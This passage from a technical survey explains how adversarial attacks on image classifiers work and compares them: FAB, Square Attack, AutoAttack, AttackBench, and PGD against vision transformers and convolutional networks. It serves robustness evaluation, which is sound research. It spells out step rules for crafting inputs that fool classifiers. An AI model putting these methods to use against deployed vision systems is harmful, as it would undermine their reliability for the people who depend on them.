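Each of the nine runs targets a different one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers don't need to tune them. Croce and Hein chose the attacks for their diversity and proposed the set as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

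### How FAB finds the boundary

PGD searches for the highest loss inside a fixed ball. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack to find the nearest point at which the label changes, without using a fixed ball.

At each step, FAB treats the logits as straight slopes around the current image. The boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class i is then a flat surface. When the budget applies to each pixel separately, the distance to that surface is

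$$\text{distance}_i = \frac{|z_i - z_y|}{\|\nabla (z_i - z_y)\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute entries of the gradient. The untargeted version of FAB picks the class with the nearest surface. It finds the closest point on that surface to the current image and the closest point to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The original image's point gets at most 10% of the weight on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is enough to stop the search from drifting away. FAB also overshoots the surface by 5%, because the real boundary curves.

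Once the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and searches from there for a smaller change. It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example.

These are its first three steps on the two-pixel image from earlier, where the margin was 0.28 − 3d₁ − 2d₂ + 25d₂²:

| Step | Estimated distance to the boundary | (d₁, d₂) after the step | Margin |
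|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | (0.0588, 0.0588) | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.018 | (0.0755, 0.0304) | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.005 | (0.0801, 0.0377) | −0.0002, fooled |

The smallest change that can fool this classifier is 0.08, with the second pixel at 0.04, so FAB's estimate is almost exact. PGD fooled the classifier at ε = 0.10, but that run doesn't show whether the classifier can be fooled at ε = 0.09, while one run of FAB gives a result for every ε.

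FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits, because multiplying them by a constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of its distance formula equally. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD left 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with the other. FAB left 0.3% with the original logits.

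FAB is not generally much stronger than PGD under the L∞ budget used here. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, average accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD, both with 100 restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was ahead by about a point. FAB had a much larger advantage under other norms.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB because the original needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes. The targeted version uses the boundary with one chosen class at a time, but any wrong label counts as a success.

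### How Square Attack works without gradients

Square Attack is a random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, every stripe is either ε brighter or ε darker than the original. The attack then repeats three operations:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. In each colour channel, set the whole square to ε above or ε below the original values, at random.
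3. Keep the change if it brings a wrong class closer to overtaking the correct one. Otherwise undo it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings, they shrink from 29 pixels across to 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. The search stops as soon as the label changes.

Square Attack changes every pixel by the full ε, except where values are clipped at black or white, so it only tries corners of the ball. APGD's proposals are also corners while its step size is 2ε, but it chooses them using the gradient instead of trial and error.

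The shapes suit convolutional networks because a small filter responds most when the attacker controls all the pixels under it, and for a given number of pixels, a square covers the most filter positions. On an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, squares of uniform sign needed 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs needed 401. On VGG-16, another such network, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

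Square Attack's most useful results are on models with masked gradients. Logit squeezing is a defence that trains a network to keep its logits small. On an MNIST network trained this way, one run of PGD left 70.6% of images correctly classified, and 10,000 restarts reduced that to 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack left 2.6%. But on the CIFAR-10 version, PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7%, while Square Attack left 7.2%. More restarts can sometimes overcome a bad gradient, but a single run of PGD would not have shown a researcher that so many were needed.

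### The test on 49 deterministic models

Croce and Hein compared each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the figure published in its paper. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues. The model's robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper, which used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. A thorough search with one kind of attack can therefore be as good as AutoAttack when the gradient is reliable.

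The original papers used different attacks and settings, and some tested only a subset of the images, so these reductions do not measure the benefit of diversity. Targeted APGD-DLR alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one on 45 models, FAB on 39, APGD-CE on 21 and Square Attack on 17. Much of the reduction therefore came from replacing a weak attack with a strong one.

### What the full set adds to its best member

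To isolate the effect of combining attacks, take the lowest of the four separate results for each model and subtract the combined one. Here is how that gain varied across the 49 models:

| Gain from the other three attacks (percentage points) | Number of models |
|---|---|
| none | 11 |
| 0.01 to 0.07 | 21 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.43 to 1.19 | 6 |
| 1.84 to 2.17 | 3 |

Running all four attacks instead of targeted APGD-DLR alone lowers robust accuracy by a median of 0.02 percentage points. The most robust of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, by Carmon and colleagues, has 59.54% accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR and 59.53% under the full set, so the other three attacks together caused errors on one more image out of 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, they caused errors on 24 more.

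The largest gain was on a network by Wang and Zhang. FAB left 29.10% of images correctly classified and the full set of attacks left 26.93%, so the other attacks succeeded on 217 images that FAB had missed.

Of the nine models with gains above 0.3 points, eight had a published robust accuracy more than 10 points above AutoAttack's. The ninth is the Atzmon network, whose large logits had made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Among the other 35 models whose published figures were within 10 points of AutoAttack's, no gain exceeded 0.30. So the attacks succeeded on noticeably different images mainly where something was wrong with the gradient or the loss. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, one good attack had already succeeded on nearly every image that the other three could break.

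Using the full set of attacks made more difference against randomised defences. In the nine results that Croce and Hein report for these defences, accuracy under the full set was 0.4 to 3.8 points lower than under the best single attack in it. Some of that gap may come from having extra tries against a classifier whose output changes from run to run.

Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network and proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its accuracy was 95.32% under APGD-CE alone and 93.96% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. As with the verified networks discussed earlier, this small margin is reassuring only about models of that kind.

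### The cost of choosing one attack in advance

The calculation above gives the best single attack an unfair advantage, because nobody knows which one it is until all four have finished. This table shows how far above AutoAttack's combined figure a researcher would have ended up by running the same single attack on all 49 models:

| Attack | Median excess (points) | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
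|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 2.9 | 9.4 | 89.5 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.1 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.6 | 3.7 | 60.8 |
| Square Attack | 9.4 | 14.2 | 88.6 |
| Best of the four, chosen afterwards | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Targeted APGD-DLR is the best choice. It gave the lowest result of any single attack on 33 models, compared with nine for Square Attack, five for FAB and none for APGD-CE. On the other two models, it tied with another attack at 0%. Targeted APGD-DLR had nine runs and APGD-CE had one, but budget is unlikely to explain most of the difference between them, since DLR also did better on average when both losses had equal budgets.

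The averages hide a few disastrous results:

| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Square Attack (%) | Targeted FAB (%) | Targeted APGD-DLR (%) | APGD-CE (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. 2020 | 93.52 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 |
| Chan et al. 2020 | 93.79 | 71.43 | 58.13 | 0.53 | 2.06 | 0.26 |
| Xiao et al. 2020 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 79.28 | 32.34 | 39.99 | 18.50 |

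On the Pang model, APGD-CE would have supported a claim of nearly 90% robust accuracy, although the network has none. Using five restarts, as in the comparison of losses, only lowered this figure to 85.58%. FAB did well on the Pang model but badly on the Chan model, where APGD-CE did well. On the Xiao model, whose output jumps between values, FAB did not fool the network on any additional images. The two forms of APGD did better, but Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 12 points below what either of them left.

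Even the combined figure for the Xiao model was too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so its result on a model like this depends almost entirely on the fourth, a short run of Square Attack's random search.

For each attack, Croce and Hein report the largest gap, on any one model, between the accuracy it left and the accuracy left by the best single attack. The gap was 59 points for FAB and 70 for Square Attack, compared with the 89 for APGD-CE and less than 12 for targeted APGD-DLR mentioned earlier. The Square Attack figure leaves out a 2019 model by Pang and colleagues that appears in the paper's appendix. Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy on that model and targeted APGD-DLR left 0.01%, so Square Attack's worst failure was almost as bad as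 APGD-CE's.

The usual ranking of attacks is reversed on MNIST. Square Attack was the best single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and tied for best on the ninth. The three gradient attacks together added at most 16 images in 10,000 on any of these models. A researcher who dropped Square Attack because it contributed nothing on CIFAR-10 would have lost the most important attack for MNIST.

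The main practical argument for a mixed set of attacks is that a single attack can badly overestimate the robustness of some models, and the accuracy measured under that attack does not show which ones. The mixed set's average benefit over targeted APGD-DLR is modest, about one point, but it is concentrated in those models.

### How AttackBench scores attacks

AutoAttack's test used one perturbation budget for each model. *AttackBench* compares 20 attacks in 102 implementations and covers all budgets at once. For each image, Cinà and colleagues record the smallest successful change that each attack finds within the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes described earlier. Attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD, have to search for the smallest ε that works, and the passes used in that search count toward the limit.

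The score compares these changes with the smallest ones that any attack found. Call the attack's result for image i dᵢ and the best known result dᵢ\*, and let ε₀ be the largest of the best known results. Then

$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*)}$$

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and dᵢ counts as ε₀ if the attack found nothing smaller. Cinà and colleagues define the score with areas under curves of robust accuracy against budget, which comes to the same thing. The average over several networks is called global optimality.

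Suppose the smallest known changes for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8 (in units of 1/255), and an attack finds changes of 2, 5 and 8 for the first three and none for the fourth. With ε₀ = 8, its score is (6 + 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 + 4 + 2 + 0), or 75%. At a budget of 2/255, the attack gives a robust accuracy of 75%, which matches the best known figure. At 6/255 it gives 50%, while the best known figure is 25%. A score therefore cannot be converted into an error at any one budget, and a difference of 0.1 between two attacks means very little.

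The test used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network in each group. The leading attack depended on how the budget limits the change:

| What the budget limits | Best on CIFAR-10 (score, %) | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed (L0) | σ-zero (98.4) | σ-zero |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | PDPGD (93.2) | APGD |
| Euclidean length (L2) | DDN and APGD (92.9 each) | DDN |
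| Largest single change (L∞) | targeted APGD (97.6) | targeted APGD |

All of these attacks follow gradients. σ-zero is designed to change as few values as possible, while DDN adjusts the length of the change separately from its direction. PDPGD, another attack related to PGD, was also second on ImageNet under the L∞ limit.

For that limit, the table supports using APGD as the main attack, but gives less support for using it alone. No attack scored 100% under any of the four limits, so even the highest-scoring attacks missed smaller changes that others found. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks.

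However, the benchmark estimates the smallest possible change using only the attacks it tests, all of which use gradients. If they all missed the same adversarial example, the estimate would be wrong and no attack's score would drop. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks, which would help with this problem.

### Errors in attack code

An attack can also fail because of bugs in its code, and Cinà and colleagues found several. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashed unless every starting image was already misclassified. The TorchAttacks library's version of DeepFool, an older attack that also looks for the nearest boundary, could fail on a batch of images because of an indexing error. A similar error stopped the L0 version of the FMN attack in the Foolbox library.

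Inefficient code weakens an attack and is harder to notice than a crash, because the result looks ordinary. For example, some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately when one backward pass for their difference would be enough, so they reach the limit on passes sooner. This may partly explain why FAB is not in the top five.

The L∞ scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 97.6% for targeted APGD to 32% for Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack. FGSM scored 62.9%. A paper that used several of the weak implementations could estimate robustness less accurately than one that used only APGD.

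Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) restate these findings in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and describe a public leaderboard of attacks, but report no new experiments. They warn against using library code unchecked, citing APGD, whose score on CIFAR-10 under the L1 limit fell from 90.9% to 26% in the ART library. The 20-point fall under the L∞ limit, described earlier, is smaller but still enough to spoil an evaluation.

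### RobustBench scores and newer attacks

AutoAttack has since become the standard test for RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers. A common test makes the models' scores comparable, but it also lets developers tailor their defenses to that test. The paper that introduced the ranking, *RobustBench*, therefore invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, particularly for models where AutoAttack's results look suspicious.

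MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network by Amini and colleagues, leads on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for it. The best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test had 59.53% robust accuracy, so the record has risen by almost 16 points under the same set of attacks. In *VanillaBench*, the ranked models' robust accuracy ranges from 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100, and from 26% to 64% on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255.

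Newer sets of attacks are designed to lower such scores further. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* combines its Probability Margin Attack with others in a set called PMA+, which it describes as stronger and faster than AutoAttack. PMA+ is a white-box method, so replacing AutoAttack with it would lose the protection Square Attack gives when gradients are useless. On the Xiao model, Square Attack gave the lowest result of any single attack, by 12 points.

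An older copy of the RobustBench table, on a page of Nicholas Carlini's website titled *Initial Query*, lists a convolutional network with a robust accuracy of 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% after its developers added MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that aims at each wrong class, fooled the network on 13 more images out of 10,000.

Gains of this size can still affect a ranking. In the same copy, the models in places 28 to 32 had scores between 60.27% and 59.53%, and two of them were only 0.02 points apart. A new attack that lowered one model's score by half a point without affecting its neighbours' scores would change their order, but not anyone's view of whether those models are robust.

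Removing parts of AutoAttack has a similarly small effect on well-behaved models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it calls much less effective than the other attacks, and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This shorter test is reasonable for comparing models that have already been through the full one. It is riskier for a new defence, because FAB was the best single attack on five of the 49 models in 2020, including four whose robustness had been badly overstated.

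The difference between AutoAttack and plain PGD can be much larger, even on a recent adversarially trained network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks to save time. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the paper's own method at ε = 8/255 had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two attacks differ in loss, search rule and number of attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity contributed. Since targeted APGD-DLR alone came close to AutoAttack on most of the 2020 models, a better loss and search may account for most of the 9-point difference.

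## Comparisons on vision transformers

Gradient attacks fool vision transformers about as easily as they fool convolutional networks. On undefended models of either kind, most iterative attacks bring robust accuracy close to zero, so it is hard to tell which attack is better. The attacks differ more clearly on adversarially trained models, where ten steps of PGD leave accuracy roughly 5 to 8 points higher than AutoAttack does. This gap seems to depend more on training than on architecture.

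### How a transformer processes an image

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early features each depend on a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer, or ViT, first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a single linear layer turns each patch into a vector. An image 224 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Attention layers then mix these vectors, which lets any patch influence any other from the first layer onwards:

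$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each patch's rows in Q, K and V are three linear transformations of its vector, and d is the length of a row of Q or K. The softmax gives each patch a set of weights over all the patches, and the layer uses these weights to return a weighted average of the rows of V for each patch.

The attention softmax, like the one in the cross-entropy loss, could weaken the gradient when one weight is close to 1. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) explain in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* that the division by √d is meant to prevent this. Each attention layer also adds its input to its output, which gives the gradient a second path around the softmax. The patches affect the gradient too. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli,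 Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial changes computed on transformers lined up with the patch borders, while those computed on ResNets (a common family of convolutional networks) had no such pattern. These differences were reasons to check whether attacks developed on convolutional networks would still work on transformers.

### Six attacks on undefended models

In their 2021 comparison, Mahmood and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, MIM, APGD-CE, a Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack and BPDA, which substitutes a usable derivative for any component that lacks one. Each attack had 1,000 images that the model classified correctly, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. The models were transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNets pretrained on a much bigger dataset. None had adversarial training. These are the CIFAR-10 results, as robust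 accuracy in per cent:

| Model | FGSM | BPDA | MIM | PGD | C&W | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.5 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 56.3 | 28.7 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-R50 (part ResNet) | 40.8 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 66.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
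| ResNet-56 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-164 | 29.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the transformers' names, B means 12 layers, L means 24, and the last number is the patch width. PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD-CE each reduced accuracy to 0.0% on all seven ImageNet models. FGSM left accuracy between 11.8% and 60.9%, and BPDA left it between 1.4% and 15.2%.

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that transformers offer no additional security against a white-box attacker. The successful attacks support this, but the experiment is much less informative as a comparison of attacks. In 11 of the 15 rows for the two datasets, PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD-CE all reach 0.0%, so any ranking of these attacks depends on the four CIFAR-10 transformers, where no figure is above 5.9%.

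The CIFAR-100 results, in the supplement, are mostly similar. The highest accuracy under PGD, MIM, C&W or APGD-CE is again for MIM on ViT-L-16, at 4.7%. The FGSM result for BiT-M-R101x3 looks odd, though, because accuracy was 85.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether the settings explain the gaps

On CIFAR-10, PGD took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to ε, 0.031. A pixel that starts at its original value can therefore reach the edge of the ball only if all 20 steps go in the same direction. MIM used the same step size and a decay factor of 1. The supplement doesn't list MIM's number of steps, but its formula divides ε by what appears to be that number, which would also make it 20.

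In a run this short, momentum can weaken the attack, as it did on the two-pixel image, because MIM may not have enough steps left to correct its direction. On ViT-L-16, PGD left 12 images correctly classified and MIM left 59. This difference of 4.7 points is too large to be sampling error, since its interval would be about ±1.6 points even if the two attacks had used separate samples. But it may come from the settings rather than the methods, and a longer run of MIM might remove it.

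The C&W attack uses 30 steps of size 0.00155. The supplement describes the original attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change, but these settings seem closer to those of PGD with the CW loss. If so, the attack's steps could add up to 1.5ε per pixel, and its extra success could come from the longer path or from the loss.

APGD has no such limit on its movement, because its first step is 2ε. The supplement lists one restart and 5,000 queries for it, but no number of iterations. A query limit is a setting of Square Attack, so the 5,000 figure may have come from shared AutoAttack code. Mahmood and colleagues chose the cross-entropy version, APGD-CE, as the best-performing form of APGD, but Croce and Hein's results on 49 models don't support that. The choice made no difference here because APGD-CE succeeded on every image.

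BPDA was weaker than PGD on every undefended model, including the ordinary ResNets, even though it had 100 steps, five times as many as PGD. These networks have no component for BPDA to replace, so with exact derivatives it should amount to a version of PGD. The weakness must therefore come from the settings or the code.

The most likely cause is the learning rate of 0.5, which is about 16 times ε on CIFAR-10. The supplement doesn't specify whether the code multiplies this rate by the sign of the gradient or by the raw gradient. If it uses the sign, every step crosses the whole ε-ball and the search can't make small adjustments. If it uses the raw gradient, the steps may be far too small.

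This version of BPDA was weak. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS, an attack that needs only the final label, reduced accuracy further than BPDA did on seven of the eight CIFAR-10 models, even though BPDA had full access to the weights.

Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check that the attention layers were not masking the gradient. BPDA is a poor test of this because every operation in the transformer already has a derivative. PGD's near-total success is better evidence that the gradient was not masked. RayS also never did better than PGD, as one would expect if the gradients were sound.

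### The same attacks after adversarial training

The supplement has a more useful comparison, on CIFAR-10 models trained with friendly adversarial training. In this method, each training attack stops soon after the label changes. A parameter τ sets how many more steps it takes, so a larger τ means training on stronger examples. The attacks now give very different results:

| Model | τ | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | MIM (%) | BPDA (%) | C&W (%) | APGD-CE (%) |
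|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 0 | 51.7 | 43.6 | 39.3 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 15.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 10 | 49.5 | 55.4 | 45.8 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-164 | 0 | 47.7 | 50.8 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-164 | 1 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-164 | 10 | 60.4 | 64.8 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 44.5 |

The text of the supplement gives the robustness of ViT-L-16 with τ = 1 as approximately 47%, which is the PGD result. The APGD-CE result in the same row of the table is 19.6%, so the quoted figure is at least 27 points too high.

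PGD did worse than FGSM on eight of the 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. MIM was stronger than PGD on all 16, although it had been slightly weaker on the undefended transformers. BPDA beat PGD on 15 of the 16.

The short path could account for much of this. Suppose that the loss is a straight slope across the ball, as adversarial training tends to make it. FGSM then moves every pixel to the best edge. If PGD starts at a random point, a pixel at position u between −ε and ε can move by at most ε in total, so it ends at min(u + ε, ε). Averaged over all starting positions, that is

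$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}\min(u+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)\,du = 0.75\,\varepsilon$$

PGD would raise the loss by only three quarters of the possible amount, while MIM, starting from the original image, would raise it by the full amount. This hardly matters on an undefended model, because a much smaller change is enough to cause a misclassification.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The supplement mentions a random start for PGD, but its formula starts at the original image, and it lists no separate settings for these models. The same concern applies to other early work on transformers, where Bhojanapalli and colleagues used eight steps of ε/8 and Aldahdooh and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10.

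With strong training (τ = 10), accuracy under PGD was 18.6 to 21.8 points higher than under APGD-CE on the three transformers, and 20.3 points higher on ResNet-164. With weak training (τ = 1), the gap was 26.3 to 27.4 points on the transformers and 21.8 on ResNet-164. PGD therefore overestimated the robustness of the transformers more than that of ResNet-164 when training was weak, but by about the same amount when it was strong.

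### Which architecture looks more robust

The choice of attack can also change which architecture ranks higher. With τ = 0, ViT-L-16 scored 4.0 points higher than ResNet-164 under FGSM but 7.2 points lower under PGD.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found the opposite reversal on undefended models. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 1/255 and compared transformers with ResNets that had the same pretraining. Among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 12.8 million images, the ResNets did better under FGSM but the transformers did better under PGD. (In a figure caption, they write only that the ResNets' advantage "disappears" under PGD.) Among models trained on ImageNet alone, transformers looked more robust than ResNets of similar size under both attacks, especially PGD.

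They suggest that the reversal comes from the large linear layer that processes the patches. This layer may make a single gradient correspond to a pattern coordinated across a wide area, which suits a one-step attack. That advantage disappears once PGD recomputes the gradient several times. They did not test this by changing the layer, so it remains a conjecture. Whatever the cause, a study that ran only FGSM would have recommended the wrong architecture for resisting PGD, the stronger attack.

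FGSM can also exaggerate the robustness advantage of transformers over CNNs. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked undefended models at five budgets from 0.1/255 to 3/255. At the largest budget, ResNet-50 mislabeled 93.9% of images under FGSM, and a pretrained ViT-L/16 mislabeled 67.3%. Under PGD with 20 iterations, both figures were 100%.

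Benz and colleagues report that transformers were generally more robust than convolutional networks but could be less robust at the smallest budget. That reversal is partly due to their success rate, which includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. The ResNets made fewer such mistakes on this test set. The table converts their PGD results into the share of initially correct images that the model still classified correctly under attack, assuming that the attack corrected no initial mistakes. The ViT in the table was trained on ImageNet alone, and Mixer-L/16 processes patches without convolution or attention.

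| Model | Correct before attack (%) | Correct at 0.1/255 (%) | Initially correct images surviving (%) | Correct at 0.3/255 (%) | Initially correct images surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 55.1 | 69.6 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 58.9 | 73.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 64.2 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

On the raw figures, ResNet-50 is the best of the three at 0.1/255 and the worst at 0.3/255. Among images classified correctly before the attack, it does not lead at either budget. Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only images that all their models classified correctly. They also concluded that undefended transformers were more robust than convolutional networks.

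Any such advantage disappears at larger perturbation budgets. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and similar accuracy on unperturbed images, both without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both had 0%.

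The kind of change an attack makes matters as well as its size. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, note that ordinary gradient attacks mostly add high-frequency detail, on which convolutional networks rely more than transformers do. They therefore built an attack that can make other kinds of change. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase (its position), and the attack adjusts the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels themselves. In each case it follows the gradient of the same objective, which favours a high cross-entropy loss and a small Euclidean change.

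When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to changes in the pixels but less robust to changes in magnitude or phase. The phase attack was the strongest of the three against ViTs and Swin-B, another transformer, while the pixel attack was the strongest against the ResNets. These attacks don't keep each pixel within ε, so their results can't be compared directly with the robust accuracies above. But they suggest that part of the transformers' apparent advantage came from the usual choice of attack.

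Kim and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. If every pixel value moves by the same amount, 40 decibels corresponds to about 2.5/255 and 30 to about 8/255. In one of their tests with a standard attack, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 decibels but about as vulnerable as they were between 30 and 35. Comparing the models at only one size of change would have shown only one of these two results.

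Rankings can also change when the budget limits something other than the largest pixel change. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained a transformer, ViT-S, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Both models used a small stack of convolutions as their first layer. Under AutoAttack with that budget, ConvNeXt-T had the higher robust accuracy, 49.5% to 48.1%. ViT-S led by 50.4% to 48.4% with a Euclidean budget, which neither model had trained for, and by 26.7% to 24.5% with a limit on the sum of the changes. The test had 5,000 images, so differences of about 2 points are close to the smallest it could detect without image-by-image results.

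### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Two studies report both PGD and AutoAttack results for adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255. Bai and colleagues tested DeiT-S and two versions of ResNet-50, one with the usual ReLU activation function and one with GELU, a smoother function that transformers normally use. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tested XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. All five models below were trained on examples from a one-step attack.

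| Model | Architecture | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | convolutional | 34.19 | 26.41 | 7.78 |
| ResNet-50, GELU | convolutional | 40.98 | 35.51 | 5.47 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 41.03 | 35.50 | 5.53 |
| XCiT-M12 | transformer | 51.50 | 45.24 | 6.26 |
| XCiT-L12 | transformer | 52.22 | 43.78 | 8.44 |

The largest gap is on a transformer and the next largest on a convolutional network. Changing the activation function of ResNet-50 reduced its gap by 2.3 points, to within 0.1 points of DeiT-S's. Five models are too few to rule out some effect of architecture, but these results show no sign that PGD is especially unreliable on transformers.

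Running PGD for more steps closed little of the gap between it and AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues increased PGD from 50 steps to 100, robust accuracy fell by 0.21 points on the ReLU network and by no more than 0.02 on the other two. AutoAttack lowered it by another 4.8 to 5.9 points. A researcher who saw that PGD had levelled off could easily have taken its result as final.

PGD gave the right result in one comparison. With 100 steps, DeiT-S and the GELU version of ResNet-50 had 40.32% and 40.27% accuracy. Under AutoAttack, they had 35.50% and 35.51%. Both attacks show a tie because PGD overestimates the two models' accuracy by nearly the same amount. PGD can therefore be adequate for comparing models when its error is similar for each, even if its absolute figures are several points too high.

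Stronger attacks reversed the ranking of the two XCiT models because they lowered the larger model's accuracy more. XCiT-L12, which is more than twice the size of XCiT-M12, had 0.72 points higher robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. It was 1.44 points lower under APGD-CE with 100 iterations and five restarts (46.14% against 47.58%), and 1.46 points lower under AutoAttack.

Replacing PGD with APGD-CE lowered accuracy by 3.92 points on XCiT-M12 and 6.08 on XCiT-L12. The rest of AutoAttack lowered both by nearly the same amount, another 2.34 and 2.36 points. So searching the same loss more thoroughly was enough to reverse the ranking. Croce and Hein found a smaller effect of search, but their PGD ran for 100 iterations and this one ran for ten.

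One-step training seems to have made the larger model, XCiT-L12, resistant to short attacks but not as robust as its PGD score suggested. When Debenedetti and colleagues retrained it with a two-step attack, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.78% to 47.60%, surpassing that of XCiT-M12.

They also measured how well short attacks work on different models. Writing L_k for the loss that PGD reaches in k steps, they compared it with the loss after 200:

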